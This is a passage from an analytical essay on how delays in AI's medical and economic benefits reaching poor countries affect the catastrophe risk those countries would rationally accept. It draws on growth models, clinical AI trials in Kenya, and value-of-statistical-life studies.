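
The finding still holds for life expectancy, though AIDS interrupted the trend. In some southern African countries, life expectancy fell by more than ten years before treatment arrived. The United Nations estimates that life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 51 years in 2000 to about 62 in 2023, while in high-income countries it rose from about 78 to 81, so the gap shrank from about 27 years to 19. The contrast with income is weaker than it was, because poor countries' economies have also grown faster on average than those of rich countries since about 2000 (Kremer, Willis and You,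 2021, *Converging to Convergence*).

Whether AI's medical gains would spread in the same way depends on which deaths they prevent. Becker and his co-authors found that most of the convergence came from fewer deaths before age 50, mainly from infections and from respiratory and digestive diseases. Progress against heart disease and other causes of death after 50 made countries less equal. In a rich country, where few people die young, AI could halve the death rate only by preventing deaths in old age, and gains of that kind have spread most slowly in the past.

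Diseases that mostly affect poor countries may have no treatment. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the global disease burden but less than 1% of research spending. AI could make research on them much cheaper, but companies will continue to favour diseases that are more profitable to treat unless funders pay them to work on neglected ones.

### Trials of AI in clinics

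AI that advises health workers could reach poor countries much sooner than a new drug, since it needs no factory and little shipping. The largest studies so far come from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during each visit. A green light means no concerns, yellow means optional advice, and red means the clinician must read a warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors then reviewed records from the visits for mistakes.

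Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. But patients did not clearly recover better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers worked from written records, so more complete notes may have made the care look better than it was. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

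*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more rigorous trial in the same network, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the AI group, but not by enough to rule out chance. The plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

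The AI group again had better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Experts rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only about 20% in full. A more capable model would not by itself get clinicians to follow good advice.

Neither study could measure the effect on deaths. Only six patients died during the randomised trial, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on such rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short to see whether better care for high blood pressure prevents a stroke years later.

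Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had already raised its compliance with treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A rural clinic with paper records would have more room to improve, but it would need new equipment and training to run the tool. The trials therefore give little reason to assume that AI in clinics would quickly bring large reductions in mortality.

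### A range for the medical delay

A delay of 5 to 20 years is a defensible estimate for drugs and vaccines that nurses can deliver. The two childhood vaccines and HIV treatment all point to about 15 years. A five-year delay would require licences to be signed and doses ordered before approval, as happened with lenacapavir, and then a much faster expansion than any of these products has achieved. The 20-year estimate allows for weaker donor support. For treatments that depend on hospitals and specialists, a delay of 40 years or more is plausible, and some products may never reach most of the people who need them.

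If AI halved the death rate but did not affect incomes, a country would keep about 91% of the gain after a 5-year delay, compared with 68% after a 20-year delay.

The delay in income gains is harder to estimate, because the figures converted from lower technology use range from 6 to 32 years. The medical delay could reasonably be 10 to 15 years shorter than the income delay if donors buy a cheap drug for everyone while local firms struggle to use AI. It could be longer by a similar amount if the main medical gains are complex treatments for old age and AI raises incomes through phones people already own. The cutoff depends on which gains arrive first. At a curvature of 2, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 24% if medical gains arrive after 10 years and income gains after 25, and about 20% if the delays are swapped.

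## Growth models of a delayed AI boom

A country that follows the frontier economies with a ten-year delay has the income today that they had ten years ago. If the frontier economies grow at 2% a year, they are about 22% richer than the follower, and if they grow at 10%, they are 2.7 times as rich. By raising growth, AI could therefore widen the income gap a great deal without lengthening the delay.

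Suppose two countries both start with an income of $1,000 per person and grow at 2% a year. AI raises growth to 10% immediately in one country and ten years later in the other.

| Year | Income with no delay | Income with a 10-year delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 | $1,649 | $1,105 | 1.5 |
| 10 | $2,718 | $1,221 | 2.2 |
| 20 | $7,389 | $3,320 | 2.2 |

*Illustrative arithmetic with continuous growth.*

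The ratio rises during the ten years when only one country has AI. Once the second country gets AI, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at 2.2. If AI instead raised growth a little more each year, the ratio would keep rising even then, because the first country would always be further along in this acceleration. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. When the road turns downhill, the leader speeds up first, and the distance between them grows while they stay 30 seconds apart.

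### How the Coefficient Giving model works

The funder Coefficient Giving published a model of this process in August 2026. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the equations. Latham-Proença makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, so a high estimate of the value of faster growth supports his work. He has published the code and a calculator for changing the assumptions, and he calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

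The model treats production as a long list of necessary tasks, each done by people or by machines. If machines do a share *f* of the tasks, output is:

output = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1−f))^(1−f)

Here *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is how productive they are. While *f* is low, extra machines soon add little, because there are too few people to do the remaining tasks. This bottleneck eases as *f* rises. At full automation, machines can build more machines, and the economy grows as fast as it can reinvest its output.

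Firms automate a task once machines can do it for less than people. Machine costs fall steadily, so firms automate tasks from easiest to hardest, and *f* follows an S-curve over time. Latham-Proença then links automation to growth with a simple curve, fixed at 2% growth with no further automation and 18% with full automation. Much of the acceleration comes late, with growth at 4.4% when machines have taken over a quarter of the tasks people do now, 7.7% at half and 12.1% at three quarters.

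The 18% comes from a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh. In their example, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 56% of output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. Investment therefore adds 28% to the stock of machines each year, and after wear the stock grows by 18%. If people invested only 25% of output, each dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents a year to reach the same growth rate, even if only 5% of the machines wore out each year. Latham-Proença describes the 18% as a published benchmark, not a forecast.

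A poor country follows the same S-curve *D* years later:

D = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine costs to labour costs in the poor country divided by the same ratio in the rich country. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of times machine costs must halve to offset it. A tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings, so if costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years.

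For example, a robot is worth buying in Seattle once it costs less than $65,000 a year, and in Lilongwe once it costs less than $2,000. The first threshold is 32.5 times the second, which gives a delay of 15 years. But if a worker in Lilongwe did only a third as much work as one in Seattle, the robot would replace three workers there, and the delay would fall to about ten years.

Latham-Proença cannot estimate the tenfold disadvantage directly and instead works backwards to it from a ten-year delay and a three-year halving time. The formula shows that these numbers are consistent with each other but provides no independent evidence for the ten-year delay.

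### The central case

In the central case, frontier economies take 15 years to automate fully, the delay is ten years and final growth is 18%. The model covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, which it counts as a frontier economy. Their average income starts at $4,200 and would grow by 2.5% a year without AI. By year 25, their incomes are about a fifth of what they would be without the delay.

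This comparison is between two futures for the same countries, not between poor and rich countries. We can use the model's equations to add a third future, in which AI never arrives.

| Future | Income per person in year 25 |
|---|---|
| No AI | $7,800 |
| AI with a 10-year delay | $22,000 |
| AI with no delay | $108,000 |

*Approximate figures calculated from Latham-Proença's equations and central assumptions.*

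People in the delayed countries are therefore almost three times as rich as they would have been without AI, but they lose most of a very large potential gain.

Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion of income, or the equivalent of saving 115 million lives. The second figure is income gains converted into lives, not a count of deaths prevented. The funder values a 1% rise in one person's income for one year at $500, in its own units, and saving a life at $3.3 million, so 6,600 such rises count as much as saving one life.

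The 25-year window makes delay look especially harmful. Within it, a ten-year delay removes about four fifths of the welfare gain from AI, because most of the delayed countries' gains come after the window ends. Latham-Proença uses logarithmic utility and does not discount welfare. With the same utility but no end date and Jones's 2% discount rate, the loss would be only 18%.

With a curvature of 2, a ten-year delay removes about a third of the gain. Assuming 2% growth without AI and the American value of a year of life, putting the model's gradual takeoff into Jones's formula gives a risk cutoff of 4.3% with no delay and 2.9% with a ten-year delay. A fivefold difference in income therefore has a fairly modest effect on the risk worth taking, because extra income adds little welfare once people are rich.

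| Assumption changed | Final growth | Ratio of incomes once the gap stops widening | Welfare loss within 25 years, compared with the central case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 5.0 | 100% |
| Machines take over half of human tasks | 7.7% | 1.8 | 37% |
| Machines take over three quarters of human tasks | 12.1% | 2.7 | 64% |
| Full automation brings 10% growth | 10% | 2.2 | 52% |
| 5-year delay | 18% | 2.2 | 60% |
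| 20-year delay | 18% | 24.5 | 123% |

*Ratios and percentages calculated from Latham-Proença's formulas and published results.*

Latham-Proença also tests a takeoff that lasts 5 years instead of 15. If the delay stays at 10 years, the welfare loss is 47% higher than in the central case. But he acknowledges that a fast takeoff is hard to reconcile with a long delay, since falling machine costs determine the length of both. If costs fell three times as fast, the takeoff would shrink to 5 years and the delay to about 3.3 years. The final income ratio would be 1.7 instead of 5.0, and the welfare loss would be roughly 40% lower than in the central case. A faster boom could therefore be better for poor countries, even in relative terms, if AI makes machines cheaper quickly enough.

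The ratio stays at five after year 25 because nothing in the model closes the gap. Coefficient Giving also considers a temporary boost to growth, in which case poor countries receive the same boost later and catch up. If the boost instead keeps growing, the gap keeps growing too. Poor countries could also grow faster than rich ones, but only if growth came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy rather than from expensive machines.

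### Where the ten-year delay comes from

According to Coefficient Giving's essay, Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries got the internet roughly 6 years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones 6 to 8 years after. But the tables in their paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, measure adoption lags from a technology's invention rather than from its adoption in rich countries. By that measure, the average lag for the internet is 6 years.

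According to the technical note, Latham-Proença got his numbers by subtracting the adoption lag of countries near the fast end of the range (the tenth percentile) from that of countries near the slow end (the ninetieth).

| Technology | Average lag from invention | Fast end | Slow end | Difference | Gap between Western and other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
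| Personal computers | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 4 |

*Years. The first three columns of figures are Comin and Mestieri's estimates, and the last is calculated from the trend lines they fitted to all 25 technologies.*

The difference between the fast and slow ends comes partly from error in the estimates and partly from differences among poor countries, not from a gap between rich and poor countries. The internet figures cover only 42 countries. The trend lines suggest an average gap of 3 to 4 years, about half of what the essay reports, although the slowest countries may well be further behind.

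A ten-year delay is still plausible. In a 2013 draft, Comin and Mestieri put Vietnam's curve for computer use 11 years behind the United States', and Fink and colleagues note that in 1994 Vietnam reached the level the United States had in 1980. But Latham-Proença describes his ten years as 6 to 8 years for arrival plus a few for lower use. If arrival accounts for only 3 or 4 years, lower use must account for most of the delay, and he sets that part by judgement.

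### The much smaller effects that the OECD and IMF expect

International organisations project far smaller gains. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) is an evidence review for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In its framework, AI's effect on a country's productivity depends on how much AI improves each task, what share of tasks it can help with and how many firms adopt it.

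AI's effect on productivity is small if any of the three factors is small. As a made-up example, suppose AI makes people 30% more productive at the tasks it helps with. In a rich country, it helps with 30% of tasks and 40% of firms adopt it within a decade, so productivity rises by about 3.6%, or 0.35% a year. In a poor country, it helps with 15% of tasks and 10% of firms adopt it, so productivity rises by less than 0.05% a year.

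Published estimates of AI's contribution to annual US growth range from almost nothing to 1.5 percentage points. Aghion and Bunel estimate about 1 point, close to what computers and the internet contributed between 1995 and 2005. For countries that lack the skills, finance and infrastructure to use AI, Chaar and colleagues report OECD projections of 0.05 to 0.3 points a year over the next decade. These projections cover OECD and G20 members, so the effect in the poorest countries could be even smaller.

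Chaar and colleagues also describe an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI might add about half as much to productivity growth in low-income countries as in advanced ones. The estimate assumes that adoption will follow a country's current preparedness for AI. They doubt this, because people in low-income countries use ChatGPT only about a tenth as much as people in rich ones, and someone without electricity or basic literacy may not be able to use AI at all. According to Coefficient Giving, another IMF study projects a total gain of about 4% over ten years for sub-Saharan Africa, even with high adoption.

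| Projection | Effect of AI on income | Risk cutoff with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, countries poorly equipped for AI | 0.05 to 0.3 points a year for ten years | 0.03% to 0.2% |
| IMF, sub-Saharan Africa with high adoption | 4% in total over ten years | 0.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel, United States | 1 point a year for ten years | 0.6% |
| Latham-Proença, central case | Growth rises to 18% over 15 years | 4.3% |

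*Cutoffs calculated from Jones's formula for income gains alone, with a curvature of 2 and the American value of a year of life. The ten-year gains are assumed to last but not to grow afterwards.*

The acceptable risk therefore depends much more on the size of the boom than on the delay. A country would accept less than a tenth as much risk for an immediate 4% gain from AI as for Latham-Proença's boom arriving ten years late.

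Coefficient Giving replies that these forecasters do not assume full automation, and that its own calculation is for readers who expect AI to be far more powerful. The reply is fair if the question is what a boom would do, but it does not address how likely a boom is. The cautious projections are also limited here because they mostly describe the spread of AI much like today's over a single decade, and a system capable of killing everyone would probably have larger economic effects. The OECD's figures are low partly because it expects AI to support growth in less advanced economies over a longer period.

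### Objections to the model

Some countries may never complete the catch-up that the model assumes. Coefficient Giving's essay begins with Mali, whose income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, argues that poor countries historically did not follow the same curve as rich ones a few years later. Many never finished adopting electricity or making effective use of computers. The essay accepts that a fixed delay is probably too optimistic, but argues that a lower ceiling for poor countries would make faster adoption even more valuable.

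A lower ceiling on automation permanently reduces the gain from AI. If machines in a poor country eventually took over only half of human tasks, and the ten-year delay remained, the country's risk cutoff would fall from 2.9% to about 2.2%.

In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) study how slowly countries catch up. They sorted countries into four groups by productivity relative to the United States and used data from 1,097 five-year periods. On average, a country took 44 years to leave the bottom group. The same calculation gives 16 years for capital per worker and 32 for schooling and skills, so countries seem to acquire machines and education faster than they learn to use them well. Compared with these times, a delay of ten years looks short for the least productive economies, though the risk calculation defines delay differently.

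AI might shorten the delay by supplying expertise that poor countries lack. A firm in Nigeria that cannot find enough chemical engineers might be able to run a plant with AI's help. Latham-Proença also expects that very high returns will speed up adoption where the main obstacle is weak incentives, but not where a country lacks electricity, skills or foreign currency. He thinks the obstacles will still outweigh AI's help.

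In Imam and Temple's model, the average time in the bottom group would fall from 44 years to about 29 if AI improved every country's chances of moving up. If AI mainly helped countries with more educated workforces, the time would rise to about 59. They chose the size of these effects for illustration, so the results show how much the time depends on which countries benefit, not which outcome is more likely.

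Poorer countries have put some earlier technologies to use more easily than others. Mobile phones spread quickly among fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala because the fishermen could use them to compare prices before choosing where to land their catch. Tractors in sub-Saharan Africa often stood idle because farmers lacked credit, fuel and repair shops. AI that diagnoses a crop disease from a photograph may also spread quickly, but AI that runs a factory is more like tractors in its need for credit, energy and maintenance.

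Regulation could also narrow the gap if unions and governments in rich countries block automation that poor countries allow. Coefficient Giving thinks this is unlikely because the United States, China and Europe are competing with each other. Even if rich democracies held back, the Gulf states would be better placed to automate than the poorest countries.

Trade might spread the gains before poor countries adopt AI themselves. They could import cheaper cars and medicines, and booming frontier economies would buy more of their exports. Latham-Proença leaves trade out of the model. Coefficient Giving replies that people still need income to buy the new goods, and that automated factories in rich countries and China would compete with Ethiopia's garment industry. It expects demand to grow mainly for minerals, energy and tourism, which would help some countries far more than others.

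This reply leads to a more serious problem for countries that depend on cheap labour. According to Andersen, the few countries that did catch up used low wages to break into export markets, then reinvested what they earned. If machines can do the same work for less, later countries may lose this route. AI itself would then lengthen the delay, which is constant in the model.

The model also assumes that robots will be able to do most physical jobs, from cooking to construction. If they cannot, growth in rich countries levels off earlier, and poor countries with many young workers can specialise in the physical work that machines still cannot do. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point would then matter much less. This assumption is perhaps the most important weakness of the central case, since AI has recently progressed much faster in mathematics and programming than in manual work.

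### Losses before the gains arrive

In the delay model, poor countries' growth stays at 2.5% a year until the AI boost arrives and then rises, so AI never makes them poorer. Latham-Proença acknowledges that he leaves out trade, capital flows, migration, exchange rates and the ownership of AI, any of which could make a country poorer than it would have been without AI.

An AI boom in rich countries could hurt poorer ones by drawing investment away. Coefficient Giving expects money to flow from poor countries to rich ones during the boom, because returns there will be higher, and treats the resulting rise in interest rates as one cause of the delay. Higher interest rates would also make it harder to build roads, power stations and ordinary factories. Some countries could also lose export markets to automation, as the World Bank warns, though copper exporters might gain. Even where average income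 rises, the people who lose their jobs may be worse off.

In a strong boom, moderate losses of this kind do not change the result much. Suppose AI lowers a poor country's growth from 2% to 1% during the ten-year wait, after which the country gets the full boost from a lower starting point. Its risk cutoff falls from 2.9% to about 2.6%.

If AI's benefits are small, the same kind of loss can remove any reason to take the risk. Suppose AI lowers a country's growth from 2% to 1.7% for ten years and then raises it to 2.3% for the next ten. The country is poorer than it would have been without AI until the end of the 20 years, when its income catches up. Unless growth stayed higher after that, only medical gains could justify accepting any risk of catastrophe.

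## How people in poor countries value risks to their lives

Most of the cutoffs calculated so far use the American value of a year of life, which is 6 times a person's annual consumption. If people in poorer countries value a year of life at a lower multiple, they would accept more risk. Jones expects a lower multiple both in the poorest countries and among low-income Americans, because extra consumption matters more to people who have little. If he is right, a poor country could have a higher risk cutoff than a rich one even if AI's gains reach it much later.

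### How the argument works

In Jones's simplest model, a person who values a year of life at 6 years of consumption will accept a 1% risk of death only for a lasting rise in consumption of more than about 6%. If they valued it at only 3 years of consumption, a rise of just over 3% would be enough.

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption relative to the American average. The value is 6 for an average American and 3.7 for someone who consumes a tenth as much. A 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount of well-being for both people, but in the model the poorer person loses less well-being by dying.

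We can now calculate the *break-even delay*, at which the poor country's cutoff falls to the level of a rich country with no delay. This delay and the others in this section are new calculations. With logarithmic utility, welfare without AI is v/r + g₀/r², where *v* is the value of a year of life, *r* is the effective discount rate and g₀ is growth without AI. At 2% for both rates, welfare is 350 in the rich country and 235 in the poor one, so:

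break-even delay = ln(350/235) / 0.02 = 20 years

The formula depends on the discount rate but not on the size of the AI boom, as long as growth eventually rises by the same amount in both countries. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the break-even delay would be 34 years.

### What wages show

Economists usually measure the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which describes how people trade money against small changes in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $940 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $9.4 million to prevent one expected death. That total is their VSL, and it is close to the figures American government agencies use. Dividing a VSL by a person's remaining years gives the value of a year of life. Jones gets his $250,000 by dividing $10 million by 40 years.

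The *income elasticity* of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere, and poor and rich people need the same proportional gain to accept a given risk. At 1.5, a country with a tenth of American income has about a thirtieth of the American VSL, and a year of life there is worth 1.9 years of consumption. Jones's argument therefore holds only if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, poor people would be less willing to gamble than rich people.

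In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimated the elasticity using 953 estimates from 68 studies of the extra pay workers receive in jobs with a higher risk of death. They corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to leave out results that look too low. They found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 in other countries, where it was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

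The American result conflicts with Jones's claim about low-income Americans. At an elasticity of 0.6, someone with half the average income would value a year of life at about 8 years of consumption, so they would need a larger proportional gain than the average American to accept the same risk.

The study is much less informative about poor countries. Of the 13 countries it covers outside the United States, only India and Pakistan are poor. The statistical model also gives each underlying study its own baseline, so the elasticity comes mainly from income differences within a study rather than from comparing India with the United States. The foreign data also have obvious problems. The average VSL was higher abroad than in the United States ($15.6 million against $13.0 million), although incomes in the foreign samples were about 30% lower. Viscusi and Masterman think foreign researchers used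 American results to judge which answers looked reasonable.

They also found that the elasticity was about 2.6 near the bottom of the range of VSL estimates and 0.35 near the top, which is indirect evidence that it is higher where people are poorer. But it cannot be very high across the whole range of incomes, because at an elasticity of 2, their average VSL for low-income countries would be about $1,000, less than two years' income.

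### A higher elasticity for poor countries

Some surveys ask people directly what they would pay for a lower risk of death. Masterman and Viscusi (2018) analysed such surveys in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* and found an income elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, recommend 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries. They argue that poor households must spend a larger share of their income on necessities, which leaves a smaller share for safety. They searched for usable research in countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years and found 26 studies in 15 countries, none of which was still low-income.

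The 1.5 is an average of the elasticities needed to get from the American VSL to each of 15 estimates in these studies. The elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6. Robinson and her co-authors first dropped 12 estimates as implausible because the VSL was either less than 20 times national income per person or higher, relative to income, than in the United States. Dropping those that were higher relative to income guaranteed that every remaining elasticity would be above 1. We therefore cannot use these studies to determine whether the elasticity is above 1, which is the main requirement of Jones's argument.

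Many of the studies also had weaknesses. Only 10 of the 18 surveys checked whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, and in 4 of those 10 they did not clearly do so. Some studies sampled people who earned less than a third of the national average or almost three times the average. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and recommend repeating any calculation with an elasticity of 1.

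### Surveys in very poor communities

In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight surveyed about 1,800 people in poor households in Kenya and Ghana, whose consumption averaged $329 a year. Interviewers explained probability with pictures, then asked people to imagine a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would save 5 of the 20. Respondents said how much they would pay for it in small instalments over the ten years (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*).

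On average, they would pay $393 (adjusted for local prices), which implies a VSL of about $79,000. They valued a year of life at 3.9 to 5.3 years of their consumption, depending on the method of analysis. The VSL was more than twice what an elasticity of 1.5 predicts for people with their incomes.

These answers are less precise than they look. Redfern and colleagues excluded more than a third of respondents from the main results for not understanding the probabilities well enough. A medicine that saved 10 people should have been worth about twice as much as one that saved 5, but people who first heard about the medicine that saved 10 offered only $216 more than people who first heard about the one that saved 5. Respondents also knew that nobody would collect the money.

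IDinsight therefore asked about the same trade-off in another way, by having respondents imagine choosing for their community between programmes that saved lives and programmes that gave poor households $1,000 each. Saving one child under five was worth about 91 of these cash transfers. This estimate is very imprecise because many people, especially in Ghana, always chose the programme that saved more lives, however much cash the other offered. IDinsight worked on the survey with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Stein and Li (2021), in *Measuring people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions*, report that respondents valued saving lives more, relative to cash, than GiveWell had assumed.

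The wording of a question can change people's answers even more than their income does. Trautmann, Xu and colleagues (2021) interviewed about 3,000 people over 40 in rural Burkina Faso for *Value of statistical life year in extreme poverty*. Respondents imagined two villages that were identical except that 5 of every 100 people died each year in one and 3 in the other. Some said what they would pay each year to move to the safer village, while others said what they would need to receive to move to the more dangerous one. Interviewers read out possible prices, up to about $2,000 for half of each group and about $10,000 for the other half.

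| Question | Prices up to about $2,000 | Prices up to about $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to move to the safer village | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Compensation to move to the more dangerous village | 10.5 | 33.5 |

*Median value of a year of life found by Trautmann and colleagues, as a multiple of national income per person.*

Most surveys ask what people would pay for safety, partly because economists consider those answers more reliable. But AI would add a danger that people do not face now, so asking what compensation they would require is closer to the choice in the risk model. Answers to that question give values well above the American value of 6, which would make people in Burkina Faso less willing to gamble than Americans even if AI's gains reached them immediately. The price list has a large effect on the answers, so it is better not to rely on any one of these numbers. An earlier survey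 in Tanzania, on which the Burkina Faso survey was based, asked about payment and found a value of 4.5.

Official practice has not settled on an elasticity either. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) produced interim estimates for World Health Organization member countries using an elasticity of 1. When they tried 1.5 for low-income countries as a check, the average VSL there fell from $360,000 to about $60,000. Robinson co-wrote both this paper and the one that recommends 1.5. Pega and colleagues count only 17 VSL studies from low- and lower-middle-income countries. In Malawi, the value of a year of life is $2,427 with an elasticity of 1 and $426 with 1.5, according to *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control*. The Malawian government had previously used $834.

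### How much delay could this offset?

The table applies these values to a country with a tenth of American consumption, which is roughly typical of lower-middle-income countries.

| Assumption | Value of a year of life | Risk cutoff with no delay, logarithmic utility | Break-even delay, logarithmic utility | Break-even delay, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same multiple of consumption everywhere (elasticity of 1) | 6.0 | 36% | 0 years | 0 years |
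| Elasticity of 1.1, as Viscusi and Masterman found outside the US | 4.8 | 41% | 10 years | 5 years |
| One logarithmic utility function for everyone | 3.7 | 46% | 20 years | 11 years |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 1.9 | 58% | 44 years | 25 years |
| Survey in Kenya and Ghana | 3.9 to 5.3 | 39% to 45% | 5 to 18 years | 3 to 10 years |

*Calculated here from Jones's formula for income gains alone, with 10% growth under AI, 2% growth without it and an effective discount rate of 2%. The last column uses the same values of a year of life with a higher curvature of utility.*

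With an elasticity of 1.5 and logarithmic utility, a poor country would accept more risk than a rich one unless its gains arrived more than 44 years later. That is longer than any of the delays we estimated by converting lower technology use into time, which ranged from 6 to 32 years. With the values from Kenya and Ghana, the poor and rich countries would accept the same risk at a delay of 5 to 18 years, so which would accept more depends on the actual delay. If the elasticity is 1, the poor country would accept less risk than the rich one with any delay.

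The break-even delays are shorter at a higher curvature of utility, because waiting then does more harm. They would be longer in the poorest countries. Average income in low-income countries is about 3% of the American level, which gives a break-even delay of 36 years with one logarithmic function for everyone and 63 years with an elasticity of 1.5. The 63-year figure requires a year of life to be worth slightly less than a year's consumption. Jones notes that this ratio should not fall below one, since people have to be alive to consume anything.

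Jones's argument is also much weaker for medical gains. A person who puts a low value on a year of life has less to lose in a catastrophe but also less to gain from living longer, and the two effects largely cancel. If AI halved the death rate and left incomes unchanged, the break-even delay would be about 5 years with one logarithmic function, compared with 20 for income gains. At an elasticity of 1.5, it would be about 13 years, compared with 44.

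All of these calculations apply evidence about small personal risks to a large risk that everyone dies. A Ghanaian farmer who would accept a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay might refuse a similar risk to her whole family. The policy questions were closer to this situation because they concerned other people's lives, and many respondents would not trade those lives for any amount of cash.

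### Why American numbers fail in poor countries

If everyone has the same utility function and its curvature is 2, anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead, which is absurd. In Jones's formula, the well-being from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a fraction of the American level. Well-being is zero at a seventh of the American level and −3 at a tenth.

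The formula then gives meaningless risk cutoffs. A country with a fourteenth of American consumption, about $2,900 a person, would have zero expected welfare without AI, because the negative value the formula assigns to years now would exactly cancel the positive value of later years, when ordinary growth has made people richer. Its cutoff would be 100%, which implies that it should accept any risk short of certain extinction. For a still poorer country, extinction would rank above a future without AI.

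The survey in Kenya and Ghana contradicts the claim that life on less than $5,700 a year is worse than death. The people interviewed lived on far less than that, yet they would give up a substantial part of their consumption for a slightly better chance of staying alive. They would have had no reason to do so if they thought their lives were worse than death.

The error comes from the formula's constant, which Jones matches only to the American value of a year of life. At lower incomes, where the formula has not been fitted to any data, a curvature of 2 determines how quickly well-being falls. Around the American level of consumption, this curvature implies an income elasticity of about 2.2, compared with the 0.5 to 0.7 that Viscusi and Masterman measured there. The problem does not affect Jones's published results, because he does not calculate cutoffs for poor countries, but it does affect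 anyone who uses his American constant to decide how much risk the world's poorest people should accept.

A simple fix is to set the constant separately for each country, using the value people there place on a year of life. The last column of the table of break-even delays does this, and none of its results depend on anyone's life being worse than death. But this requires good estimates from poor countries, which barely exist.

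### Attitudes to AI

In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, included in Stanford's AI Index Report 2025, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Only 39% agreed in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. This pattern could mean that people in poorer countries are more willing to take risks with AI, but there are other explanations.

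The question was about products and services, and most people probably thought of chatbots, translation or their own jobs when they answered. Someone can be enthusiastic about all of these and still refuse a 4% chance that everyone dies. Their optimism may also reflect a belief that the danger is very small rather than a willingness to accept it. A person who expects AI to bring large benefits soon would accept less risk if they learned that the benefits would arrive 20 years late.

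The poll also leaves out the countries that matter most to Jones's argument. China, Indonesia and Thailand are middle-income countries, and Ipsos recruits people online, so its samples there are richer, more urban and better educated than the population. To measure how much catastrophe risk people would accept, a survey would have to state the risk, the gain and when the gain would arrive. This would probably be hard, because many respondents in the Kenyan and Ghanaian interviews could not tell, even after training, how much larger a risk of 10 in 1,000 is than a risk of 10 in 10,000.

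## The risk a global planner would accept

No country can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone, so in practice the world can have only one risk cutoff. In the opening example, the global planner's cutoff lay between those of the two countries, and a short derivation shows that this is always the case. The global figures below are new calculations from Jones's formula.

### How national cutoffs combine

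Let *n* be a country's share of the world's population and *U* the welfare of an average person there without AI. Let *B* be that person's gain from AI if nobody dies, valued at deployment and already reduced by any delay. The sign Σ means a sum over all countries. Deploying AI raises expected world welfare when:

(1 − risk) × Σ n(U + B) > Σ nU

The two sides are equal at the cutoff, so:

global cutoff = Σ nB / Σ n(U + B)

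This is the world's total gain divided by its total welfare with AI. For a single country, the formula reduces to B/(U + B), which is that country's own cutoff. We can therefore replace *nB* with n(U + B) times the national cutoff:

global cutoff = Σ [n(U + B) × national cutoff] / Σ n(U + B)

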